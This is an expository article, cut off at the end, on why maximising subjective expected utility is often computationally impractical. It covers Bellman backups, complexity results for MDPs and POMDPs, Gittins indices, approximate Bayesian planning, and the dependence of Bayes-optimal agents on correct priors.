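# Why maximising subjective expected utility is often impractical, and how policy search relaxes its assumptions

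## Expected utility, priors and policies

Subjective expected utility (SEU) theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, and much of artificial intelligence and control engineering rests on it. In the theory, an agent assigns each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The idea of averaging utilities goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain why a gamble with an infinite expected payout seems worth only a small sum of money. Leonard Savage gave the theory its modern form in 1954.

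An agent that has to act many times in a row chooses a policy, a rule that covers every situation it might meet. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, argued that finding the best policy is often impossible in practice, and that committing to it is often hard to justify. They proposed treating the best policy as uncertain, so that a search procedure may return a probability distribution over candidate policies instead of the single policy that the theory requires.

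### Actions, observations, histories

At each step t, an agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set, and its environment returns an observation oₜ from another finite set. For example, if a doctor gives each patient in turn one of two drugs, the choice of drug is the action and whether the patient recovers is the observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the agent plans, so a full history h is a string of T action-observation pairs, a₁o₁a₂o₂….

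A policy, written π, gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions, for every history. The doctor's policy must therefore specify what to prescribe after nine recoveries in a row and also after nine failures, although at most one of these will happen. The environment gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history and latest action. The utility U(h) is a function of the full history h. It is often a sum of rewards, such as the number of patients who recover, but the theory doesn't require this.

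Write hₜ₋₁ for the history before step t. The probability that the agent assigns to a full history, if it follows π, is then a product of two parts:

P(h | π) = [ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) ] × [ ∏ₜ P(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) ]

The left bracket is the policy part and the right bracket is the prediction part, the agent's model of how the environment behaves. The subjective expected utility of the policy is the sum over all full histories of probability times utility:

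SEU(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · U(h)

The agent can alter only the left bracket, so it takes the prediction part and the utilities as fixed and looks for the policy that maximises the sum. Ortega and Braun call a choice "rational" only if this maximisation can explain it. They count any other choice as irrational, or "at best *bounded rational*".

### Whose probabilities?

Both the utilities and the probabilities in subjective expected utility are subjective. The utilities express what the agent wants, and the probabilities express what the agent believes, whether or not those beliefs are any good. Unlike lottery tickets, most decisions do not come with known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. Even if she has excellent weather statistics for the region, she still has to judge how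 far to trust them and whether they apply to that day.

The SEU formula uses the agent's predictions whether or not they match the world, so "optimal" in this theory always means optimal relative to a model. Ortega's doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010), therefore distinguishes subjective expected utility from true expected utility, which replaces the agent's predictions with the environment's actual probabilities. The two are equal if the agent's model is exactly right. If it is not, little can be said in general about which is larger.

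The usual justification for maximising expected utility, rather than, say, guarding against the worst case, is a pair of representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) started from preferences over lotteries, options in which each prize has a known probability. They assumed that these preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitive, continuous (if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B) and independent (mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged). Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Savage dropped the assumption that probabilities are known. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world,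 and from preferences that obey his axioms he derived both a utility function and a probability function. Preferences can reveal beliefs because someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads more likely.

Ortega extended Savage's scheme to agents that take a sequence of actions. In this version, a state of the world specifies how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do, an outcome is a full history, and an act is a table listing the history that a given policy would produce in each state. Savage's axioms require an infinite set of states, but Ortega works with finite sets and takes the probabilities and utilities as given.

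The axioms have critics. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, because removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, and by independence this should not change which option a person prefers. Whether the axiom is wrong or the people are making a mistake is still in dispute, but Ortega and Braun's complaint does not depend on the answer. The theorems establish that preferences of a certain kind can be described as maximising expected utility, but they contain no method for finding the maximum, so an agent could accept every axiom and still not know what to choose.

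### When the environment is unknown

So far the agent has had one model of its environment. More often it has several candidate models, labelled by θ, and does not know which is true. The agent gives each one a probability P(θ) before any interaction, and these probabilities are its prior.

SEU theory handles this case in two steps. First the agent averages the candidates, weighted by the prior, into a single predictive model called the Bayesian mixture:

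P(o₁o₂… | a₁a₂…) = Σ_θ P(θ) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | θ, hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Then it treats this mixture as a known environment and looks for the policy with the highest expected utility there, which is the Bayes-optimal policy.

For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.2 probability of landing heads, and a correct guess of the next toss is worth 1. The agent's overall probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Guessing heads is therefore worth 0.55 and guessing tails 0.45, so the SEU choice is heads. Neither possible coin has a bias of 0.55, because that figure combines the randomness of the toss with the agent's uncertainty about the coin's bias.

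With a second toss, the agent can learn from the first. If the first toss comes up heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.9 coin from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the mixture's probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.77. After tails, the probability of the 0.9 coin drops to about 0.11 and the better guess is tails, which is right with probability 0.72. Averaged over both cases, the second guess is worth 0.75. The best policy for two tosses is "heads, then whatever came up first", worth 1.30 in total, while guessing heads twice is worth only 1.10. The agent needs no separate learning rule, because the mixture's conditional probabilities already include the updating. Ortega notes that some familiar predictors are implicitly mixtures. For example, if the prior spreads evenly over every possible bias instead of just two, the predicted probability of heads after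 h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2).

A policy's expected utility under the agent's beliefs is the average of its expected utilities in the candidate environments (Dimitrakakis and Ortner, 2023, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning*). The Bayes-optimal value, which is the highest expected utility a single policy can achieve under those beliefs, can be lower than the average of the separate optima but never higher. Someone who knew which coin was in play would guess heads with the first and tails with the second, and would be right with probability 0.9 or 0.8, on average 0.85. The agent is right with probability 0.55, because it doesn't know which coin is in play and has to use one policy for both.

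### Exploring without a bonus for exploring

In the coin game, the agent sees the toss whatever it guesses. Usually, what an agent learns depends on what it does, so it faces the exploration-exploitation trade-off between using the option that has served well so far and trying another that might be better. Dimitrakakis and Ortner give the example of a traveller who has found a satisfactory restaurant and hears good things about a second one. On the last evening of the holiday, the familiar restaurant is probably the better choice. Early in the stay, there is more reason to try the second, because a bad meal would spoil only one evening, while a good restaurant could be enjoyed on all the remaining ones.

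Suppose the familiar restaurant serves a good meal with a known probability of 0.6, while the new one, like the coin, has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.2, each equally likely. A good meal is worth 1. With one evening left, the familiar place has the higher expected utility, 0.60 against 0.55. With two evenings left, the traveller has more policies to compare. Staying with the familiar place is worth 1.20. Trying the new place first, then returning there if the meal was good and going back to the familiar place if it wasn't, is worth 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.245. Exploring lowers expected utility by 0.05 on the first evening and raises it by 0.095 on the second.

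Maximising SEU accounts for the value of exploration without a separate reward for curiosity. A policy specifies what to do after each history, and the SEU sum runs over full histories, so the value of the first choice already includes the benefit of a better-informed second choice. That is why Ortega and Braun write that this scheme "directly bypasses the exploration-exploitation dilemma". Many practical learning algorithms keep only a current best guess at the policy, so they need an extra device to make them try other things. The Bayes-optimal policy needs no such device, but its balance between exploring and exploiting is only as good as the prior behind it. A traveller who wrongly gave the new restaurant a 5% chance of being the good kind would stay away, and that choice would still be optimal under the theory, whose only standard is expected utility under the traveller's own prior.

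### Why randomising never helps

A policy may choose some of its actions at random, but under SEU theory this never improves on the best deterministic policy. Suppose the agent in the coin game guesses heads with probability p. Its expected utility is 0.55p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.10p. This is linear in p, so it reaches its maximum at an endpoint, here p = 1, where the agent always guesses heads. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point for a single decision. Expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so at least one optimal policy puts all its probability on one action.

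The argument extends to many steps. An agent with a random policy could make all its random choices in advance, drawing one action for every possible history before the first step and then following the resulting fixed plan. A random policy is therefore a weighted mixture of deterministic policies, and its SEU is the weighted average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest SEU among them. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one has the highest SEU, and no random policy beats it. Where several actions are equally good, the agent may randomise among them, but it gains nothing by doing so.

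If the environment's probabilities don't depend on how the agent chooses, acting on a policy drawn from a distribution can at best match the SEU of the best deterministic policy, and it does worse whenever the draw can land on an inferior one. This holds whether the environment is known or is an average over possible environments. The independence assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can work out a fixed plan in advance. Where it holds, any case for using a distribution over policies instead of a single policy has to rest on something other than the agent's own SEU.

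Ortega and Braun identify two obstacles to maximising subjective expected utility that the formula does not resolve. First, the computation needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the horizon, so it is unclear how an agent could find it. Second, the agent must devote that computation to a single policy, fixed before its first interaction, when it has no evidence yet that its model or prior is adequate.

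## Why the optimal policy is so expensive to compute

The standard way to find the best policy is to start at the last step and work backwards. Every possible course of events fits on a tree, which branches for each action the agent might take, then for each observation the environment might return, and so on up to step T. Each path from the root to a tip is one full history, and the agent knows its utility. From the tips, the calculation moves towards the root and gives each earlier history a value V, the highest expected utility still attainable from there. Where the environment moves, it averages over the observations, and where the agent moves, it takes the maximum over the actions:

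V(hₜ₋₁) = max_a Σ_o P(o | hₜ₋₁, a) · V(hₜ₋₁ a o), starting from V(h) = U(h) at the tips

This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and the backward procedure for solving it is a form of dynamic programming.

For the traveller with two evenings left, the calculation starts with the second evening. That evening can begin in one of four positions, because the first offers two restaurants, each with two possible results. After a good meal at the new place, the best choice is to go back, which is worth 0.773. In the other three positions, the best choice is the familiar place, which is worth 0.6. With these choices settled, the calculation moves back to the first evening and averages over the possible results of the first meal. This gives the same totals as before, 1.245 for trying the new place and 1.20 for the familiar one.

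### The size of the tree

With |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations, each step multiplies the number of paths by |A| × |O|. After T steps, the tree has (|A| × |O|)^T tips, and the calculation has to visit all of them. With two actions and two observations, the earlier levels together add only about a third to the work. The amount of computation is therefore of order (|A| × |O|)^T, the figure Ortega and Braun give.

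The backward calculation already takes far less computation than listing every deterministic policy and comparing their expected utilities. Under a deterministic policy, past observations determine past actions, so the policy only needs to specify one action for each string of past observations. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 such strings, and therefore 2^(2^T − 1) deterministic policies.

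| Horizon T | Full histories | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 2^7 = 128 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | a number with over 315,000 digits |

Working backwards avoids the list because it settles each decision separately. The traveller's best choice after a good meal does not depend on what they would do after a bad one.

Even so, the computation soon takes too long to be practical. A computer that handles a billion histories a second takes about 18 minutes for T = 20, 37 years for T = 30 and 38 million years for T = 40. A computer a thousand times faster could extend the horizon by only five steps in the same time. Memory is a smaller problem, because the computer can go through the tree one path at a time and store only the current path and a few running totals.

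### When the agent can see the state

The tree contains a lot of repetition if different histories lead to the same situation. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent can see the current state, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on that state and the agent's action, and the utility is the sum of the rewards. How the agent reached a state then makes no difference to what it should do next, so the calculation needs one value per state and time step instead of one per history.

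At each step, the calculation averages over the possible next states for every state and action. With |S| states, |A| actions and T steps, this takes about |S|² × |A| × T multiplications. For 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, that is 5 million, which is trivial for a computer. The tree of histories for the same problem would have 10^150 leaves.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis analysed this problem using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of their description. Methods for known MDPs already ran in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This means that it is among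 the hardest problems in P, so spreading the work over many processors probably won't speed it up dramatically.

All this assumes a description that lists every state. A machine with 50 on/off switches has 2^50 states, about 10^15, but a page might be enough to describe it. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* states that for some very compact descriptions, the optimal policy provably cannot be computed in time polynomial in their length.

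### Planning over future beliefs

An agent often cannot see the state, or doesn't know the probabilities that govern it. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, such as noisy sensor readings. An unknown MDP can be treated as a POMDP by adding to the state a hidden label θ, which identifies the true environment among the candidates and never changes.

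What matters for the agent's next choice is then its belief, a probability for each possible hidden state. Beliefs obey the Markov property, since Bayes' rule computes the next belief from the current one, the action and the observation. The agent can therefore treat its belief b as the state of a new, fully visible MDP:

V(b) = max_a [ r(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The formula looks like the one for a known MDP, but every history may lead to a different belief, so the number of beliefs to evaluate can grow as fast as the tree. An agent that plans this way has to work out what it would believe and do after each possible history, including when it would choose actions for the information they provide.

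Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the optimal policy for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and going through the tree one path at a time needs only that much memory. Nearly all specialists believe that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. They also consider these problems even less likely to have fast solutions than NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

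Working out the optimal policy in advance and giving the agent a compact version of it probably wouldn't help either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent with polynomial memory and polynomial time per step most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy in general.

If the agent receives no observations, the problem becomes NP-complete. A policy is then a string of T actions, and a good one is easy to check but hard to find. A standard construction shows why. It uses a logical formula with many clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The environment secretly picks one clause at random. The agent sets the variables to true or false one by one, sees nothing until the end, and receives 1 if its settings satisfy the secret clause.

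An agent that knew the clause would only have to make x true. If the agent doesn't know the clause, a policy's expected utility is the fraction of clauses that its settings satisfy, so the best policy scores 1 only if some combination of settings satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The Bayesian mixture is therefore hard to solve even though each candidate environment is easy on its own. Some unknown environments have fast solutions, but Ortega and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum for unknown MDPs in general.

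### Problems that no algorithm can solve

With a finite horizon, exhaustive calculation always finishes, but it may never finish if the horizon is infinite or has no fixed limit. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. The result holds for total reward, average reward and discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight.

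The impossibility holds even in small environments. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, studied machines that change state at random in response to input symbols. The question is whether any string of symbols makes the machine accept with high enough probability. An agent that acts without observing anything faces the same question. Rote constructed a single machine with 7 states and 5 symbols for which no algorithm can answer this question in every case. Only the starting distribution, which corresponds to the agent's prior over the initial state, varies between cases.

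When rewards are discounted, an approximately optimal policy is computable. Madani and colleagues extend their impossibility result to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that a reward k steps ahead counts 0.9^k as much as one now. The rewards from step T onwards are then worth at most 10 × 0.9^T in total, which is less than 0.01 when T = 66. An agent can ignore those rewards and plan over the first 66 steps, but with two actions and two observations the tree still has about 5 × 10^39 tips.

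Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced in 2000, is incomputable for a different reason. AIXI maximises expected reward under a prior that covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Computing this prior exactly would require knowing which programs ever produce the relevant output, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. This obstacle would remain even if AIXI planned only one step ahead. Hutter also described a computable variant, AIXItl, that considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2^l operations per action, which is too many for any computer when l = 100.

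### Structure that makes the problem small

Ortega and Braun acknowledge that the calculation is tractable in special cases, under assumptions that "reduce the effective size of the problem". One such case is a doctor choosing between two drugs for each patient. If each drug has a fixed but unknown chance of success, the order of the results is irrelevant, and the doctor's belief depends only on the number of successes and failures with each drug. Up to T = 50, these four counts can take 316,251 combinations, compared with about 10^30 histories. A laptop can work backwards through all these combinations in seconds.

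The number of combinations grows roughly as T^4, which is manageable. But with ten drugs there are twenty counts, and about 1.6 × 10^17 combinations at T = 50. In the 1970s, John Gittins found a way to avoid working through all the combinations in problems of this type, known as multi-armed bandits, where each option is an "arm". He showed that the agent can calculate an index for each arm from that arm's record alone, and that always choosing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. Ten arms with 100 possible records each have 10^20 joint states, but the agent only needs to solve ten problems with 100 states each.

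The index is the highest average reward that the agent could get from the arm by choosing when to abandon it, with both rewards and time discounted. Suppose the traveller's stay is now endless and each successive evening is discounted by a factor of 0.9. One plan is to try the new restaurant, then return every evening if the first meal is good and never if it is bad. This plan yields an expected discounted reward of 4.375 over an expected discounted time of 5.95, or about 0.74 per evening. The new restaurant's index is at least that, so it exceeds the familiar restaurant's 0.6, even though the first meal at the new restaurant has only a 0.55 probability of being good.

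Gittins's theorem assumes a known prior, geometric discounting over an infinite horizon, and independent arms that don't change when the agent isn't choosing them. If a result on one arm is evidence about another, the problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each arm. A fixed final date can also make the index rule suboptimal.

Engineers rely on a different simplification in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, the observations are linear with the same kind of noise, and the loss is a sum of squares. The agent's belief about the state then stays a normal distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. The best action is a fixed matrix times the mean, and the computation per step is of order n³ for a state with n variables. The agent has no reason to explore,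 because its actions do not affect how accurately it can estimate the state. This holds only if the engineer knows the coefficients. If they are uncertain, some actions reveal more about them than others, and the agent must again plan over beliefs.

Other favourable cases may exist even over infinite horizons. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) identifies a class of processes without observations for which approximating the best long-run average is decidable. But not every problem has structure that makes it easier to solve. Ortega and colleagues compare the general case to finding the longest straw in a huge unsorted heap. The searcher has no symmetry to use for grouping the straws, and so no obvious better method than picking them at random until one is long enough.

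### Settling for nearly the best

An agent that doesn't need the exact optimum can estimate the averages in the tree from samples, an idea that Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng developed for large MDPs. If the agent draws C sample observations after each action instead of considering all of them, the tree has (|A| × C)^T tips, however many observations are possible. This makes the tree much smaller in environments with millions of states, but its size still grows exponentially with the horizon T.

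Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, which Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan introduced in 2012, searches the tree selectively. Before each simulated run, the algorithm draws one environment from the agent's current beliefs and uses it throughout. Within the run, it tends to choose actions that did well in earlier runs or that it has seldom tried. It records the average result of each action taken after each simulated history. After many runs, the agent takes the action with the best average.

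Drawing a single environment per run still accounts for the agent's uncertainty. For a given policy, drawing θ once and then generating observations from it produces each history with the same probability that the Bayesian mixture assigns. The search also stores its averages by history, not by environment, so it cannot tailor its actions to the θ behind a particular run. The algorithm therefore accounts for the value of information without applying Bayes' rule at every branch. (Thompson sampling also draws one environment, but it acts as if that environment were the true one, which takes less computation.) Guez and colleagues reported that their method clearly beat earlier Bayesian algorithms on several standard problems and worked in a grid world with infinitely many states.

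The estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of runs grows, but we can infer little from this about how good the policy is after a thousand runs. The search can easily miss a valuable action if its reward appears only after a long, precise sequence of steps. The method is good evidence that useful approximation is possible in particular environments, but not that every problem has a fast algorithm with a guaranteed margin of error.

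The game with the secret clause shows why a general guarantee is unlikely. An agent that sets its variables at random satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8, so it gets at least 7/8 of the maximum without any search. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that improving on this fraction by any fixed margin is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would therefore yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Suppose the game runs for six rounds, with a new secret clause in each, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it satisfies all six. If some setting satisfies every clause, the best policy is worth 1. If no setting satisfies much more than 7/8 of them, no policy is worth much more than (7/8)^6, or about 0.45. A fast algorithm that always achieved at least half the optimum could tell these two cases apart. Håstad's theorem rules out such an algorithm unless P = NP. With more rounds, the same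 argument rules out any smaller fixed fraction.

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for several types of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the optimum, or within a constant amount of it, unless P equals NP, PSPACE or EXP, depending on the type. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is known to be larger than P, so no such algorithm exists for the types where the condition is P = EXP.

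Another compromise is to consider only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines this restriction for POMDPs that run for a finite number of steps. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, which makes it no harder than PSPACE-complete problems, but no known method comes close to solving it quickly in general. Even calculating the exact expected reward of one given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A rough estimate takes much less computation. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 simulated runs has a standard error of at most 0.005. Policy search can therefore test a candidate by simulation, but it still has no fast way to find the best one in general.

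These results concern worst cases, which an agent may never meet. The economist Modibo Camara answers this objection in *Tractable Choice* (2023). Suppose an algorithm takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and pick an inferior option if it has not finished. Camara accepts that this may be sensible, but it is not rational in the standard sense, because expected utility theory requires the best choice every time. On this view, the objection is a reason to relax the definition of rationality, not evidence that agents can maximise expected utility.

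### Which utilities an agent can afford to maximise

Maximising expected utility can be hard even without a long horizon or an unknown environment. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) considers a single decision with known probabilities but many parts, such as choosing among dozens of assets or hundreds of groceries. The outcome is a list of random quantities X₁, …, Xₙ. Camara calls choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if a computer could make them in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.

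Suppose first that the parts are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset the money comes from. Assuming that P ≠ NP, Camara proved that choices can be both rational and tractable only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, u(x) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ). The investor can then decide on each asset separately. With 100 assets and two options for each, this means comparing 100 pairs instead of 2^100 combinations. But this form excludes ordinary preferences, such as wanting to avoid risk to total income. If utility depends on total income, it is a sum of separate terms only when the investor is indifferent to risk, because any other attitude to risk makes utility curve with the total.

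If the parts are not interchangeable, a looser condition applies, which Camara calls Hadwiger separability. The condition concerns a graph with a dot for each part. Two dots are linked if the utility function cannot be split into one term that leaves out the first part and another that leaves out the second. The condition limits how densely the dots are connected by requiring that the largest fully linked network one can form by merging linked dots grows at most logarithmically with n.

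A consumer choosing where to live and which sunscreen and winter coat to buy can meet the condition. The best sunscreen and the best coat both depend on the location but not on each other, so the consumer can find the best of each for every possible location and then choose the location. Camara showed that utility functions of this kind are tractable to maximise and that others are not. The proof that the others are intractable relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. This is roughly the claim that some NP problems take exponential time even with advice prepared for each input length.

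For many real objectives that fail this condition, no tractable way of choosing can both guarantee a non-zero fraction of the best attainable payoff and be consistent with maximising the expected value of any utility function. This result assumes that some NP problems have no fast solution, even with prepared advice of polynomial length. If the agent drops consistency, tractable algorithms can guarantee at least half of the best attainable payoff. Camara writes that such an agent can be "objectively better off" using heuristics that would not look rational to an outside observer.

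Some of these algorithms are greedy, taking whatever looks best at each stage, and others choose at random. Randomising provably never beats the best deterministic policy, but a random algorithm can still be useful in these problems because the agent has no fast way to find that policy.

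## The cost of needing a correct prior before acting

The second obstacle is having to fix a policy before any evidence comes in. Ortega and Braun call such a policy "a very risky bet". This obstacle would partly remain even with unlimited computation.

A policy is a contingent plan, like "heads, then whatever came up first" in the coin game. A Bayes-optimal agent updates after every observation, so it can learn. The objection must therefore be to how much effort the agent spends in advance and how far its later learning depends on its initial prior.

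With two possible observations and a horizon of 20, a deterministic policy contains 1,048,575 instructions, one for each string of past observations, and the agent will use only 20 of them. Working out each action only when it is needed saves little, because the first choice already requires the whole tree of possible actions and observations. If there are also two actions, the tree that remains after one step is a quarter of the size, so even an agent that recalculates from scratch at every step does three-quarters of its total work before its first observation. That work is wasted if the early observations show that the model was badly wrong.

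The agent's beliefs depend on its prior because Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate environment's prior probability by how well that candidate predicted the evidence. A candidate with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so the agent can only redistribute its confidence among the environments it considered possible at the start.

### What a prior has to contain

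An agent in an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions may know the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Each of the 40 state-action pairs has 10 possible next states, whose probabilities must sum to 1, so nine of them are free. That makes 360 free numbers, and each setting of them is one model of the environment. A prior has to give a probability to every setting. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^360 settings, or about 2 × 10^108.

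Nobody can specify the required prior by introspection, so researchers pick a convenient family of priors. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) uses a common one, which gives each state-action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities with one parameter for each possible outcome. Setting every parameter to 1 makes all lists equally likely, which looks like a neutral way to express ignorance.

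This prior makes fairly strong assumptions. If an action has led to a particular state k times in n trials, the predicted probability that it will do so again is (k + 1)/(n + 10). An action that has led to the same state five times out of five therefore gets a probability of only 0.4. Even in an environment with no randomness, the agent needs 80 identical results before the probability reaches 0.9. It also has to start afresh for each of the 40 combinations, because the prior treats them as independent, so finding that "left" moves it left in nine rooms doesn't change its predictions for the tenth.

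In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory formalises the first. Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to choose now, in every detail, one policy for the rest of their life. Savage himself called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability.

He therefore meant the theory for "small worlds", decisions simple enough that a person can list the relevant possibilities. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. There are two states of the world, so the prior is a single number, the probability that the sixth egg is rotten.

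Sequential problems quickly become too large for this approach. In Ortega's version of Savage's scheme, a problem with two actions and two observations has 4 states of the world for one step, 16,384 for three steps and about 10^616 for ten, because each state specifies the environment's response to every possible action.

People can always make a world small by leaving things out, but Savage admitted that he could not fully explain how they arrive at such simplifications or justify them. The economist Ken Binmore argued in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and that macroeconomics and high finance are not small worlds.

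### What a well-specified prior buys

The usual assumption is that the prior gives the true environment at least some positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this realizability. When it holds, the mixture's predictions converge with probability one to the true environment's probabilities, but only along the history that the agent actually produces. The agent learns the value of its own policy but may remain wrong forever about actions it never takes.

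*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves two results about how well the Bayes-optimal policy performs. The first is that it is Pareto-optimal: no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have higher average performance across the candidates, weighted by the prior, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy maximises that average.

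Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if, as the horizon grows, its average reward per step approaches the best possible in whichever candidate environment is the true one. The second result, which he proved, is that if any policy is self-optimizing for a given set of candidates, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

Suppose some policy falls short of the optimum by at most Δ in total reward, whichever candidate environment is true. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average reward under the prior, so its average shortfall is also at most Δ. If the true environment has prior probability w, it contributes w times its own shortfall to that average, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall there is at most Δ/w.

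With Δ = 20 and w = 0.1, the agent loses at most 200. With w = 0.001, the bound is 20,000, which guarantees nothing for an agent that can earn at most 1 per step over 10,000 steps. Even a well-specified prior can therefore fail to give the agent a useful guarantee for a very long time.

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic MDPs, in which some policy keeps returning to every state, so no mistake is permanent. He showed that for a finite set of such environments, the loss per step shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of steps. At that rate, reducing the loss per step to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps.

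### When the truth is not among the candidates

Prediction keeps one guarantee even without realizability. The mixture gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that a candidate with prior weight w gives it. So if a prediction's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that candidate's by at most ln(1/w). In the coin game this is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many tosses there are. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results about how well AIXI acts, rather than how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

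The coin game shows that an agent can predict well relative to its hypotheses and still make bad decisions. The agent thinks that the coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.2. Suppose that the actual probability is 0.55. Before the first toss, the agent's overall probability of heads happens to be right, so it guesses heads, which is the better guess. As it updates by Bayes' rule, it comes to favour the 0.2 hypothesis whenever fewer than about 58% of the tosses have landed heads. After 1,000 tosses, there is a 97% chance that it favours that hypothesis and guesses tails. It will then be right 45% of the time, whereas it would have been right 55% of the time if it had ignored the evidence and kept guessing heads.

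The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, beliefs settle on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence measures how much a candidate's probabilities differ from the true ones, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and the probability the candidate assigns to it. Here it is about 0.30 for the 0.2 coin and 0.41 for the 0.9 coin, which does worse because it assigns tails a low probability. KL divergence takes no account of utilities, so in general the best policy under the closest model need not be the best one available.

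If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent's beliefs may never settle. For example, an agent that considers only coin biases of 0.25 and 0.75, and observes flips of a fair coin, will forever swing between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

Beliefs can also fail to settle on the closest model when only one model is closest. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. About half the points had X spread evenly between −1 and 1, with Y pure noise around zero. The other half lay exactly at (0, 0). The candidate models for predicting Y from X were polynomials of increasing degree, all of which wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere.

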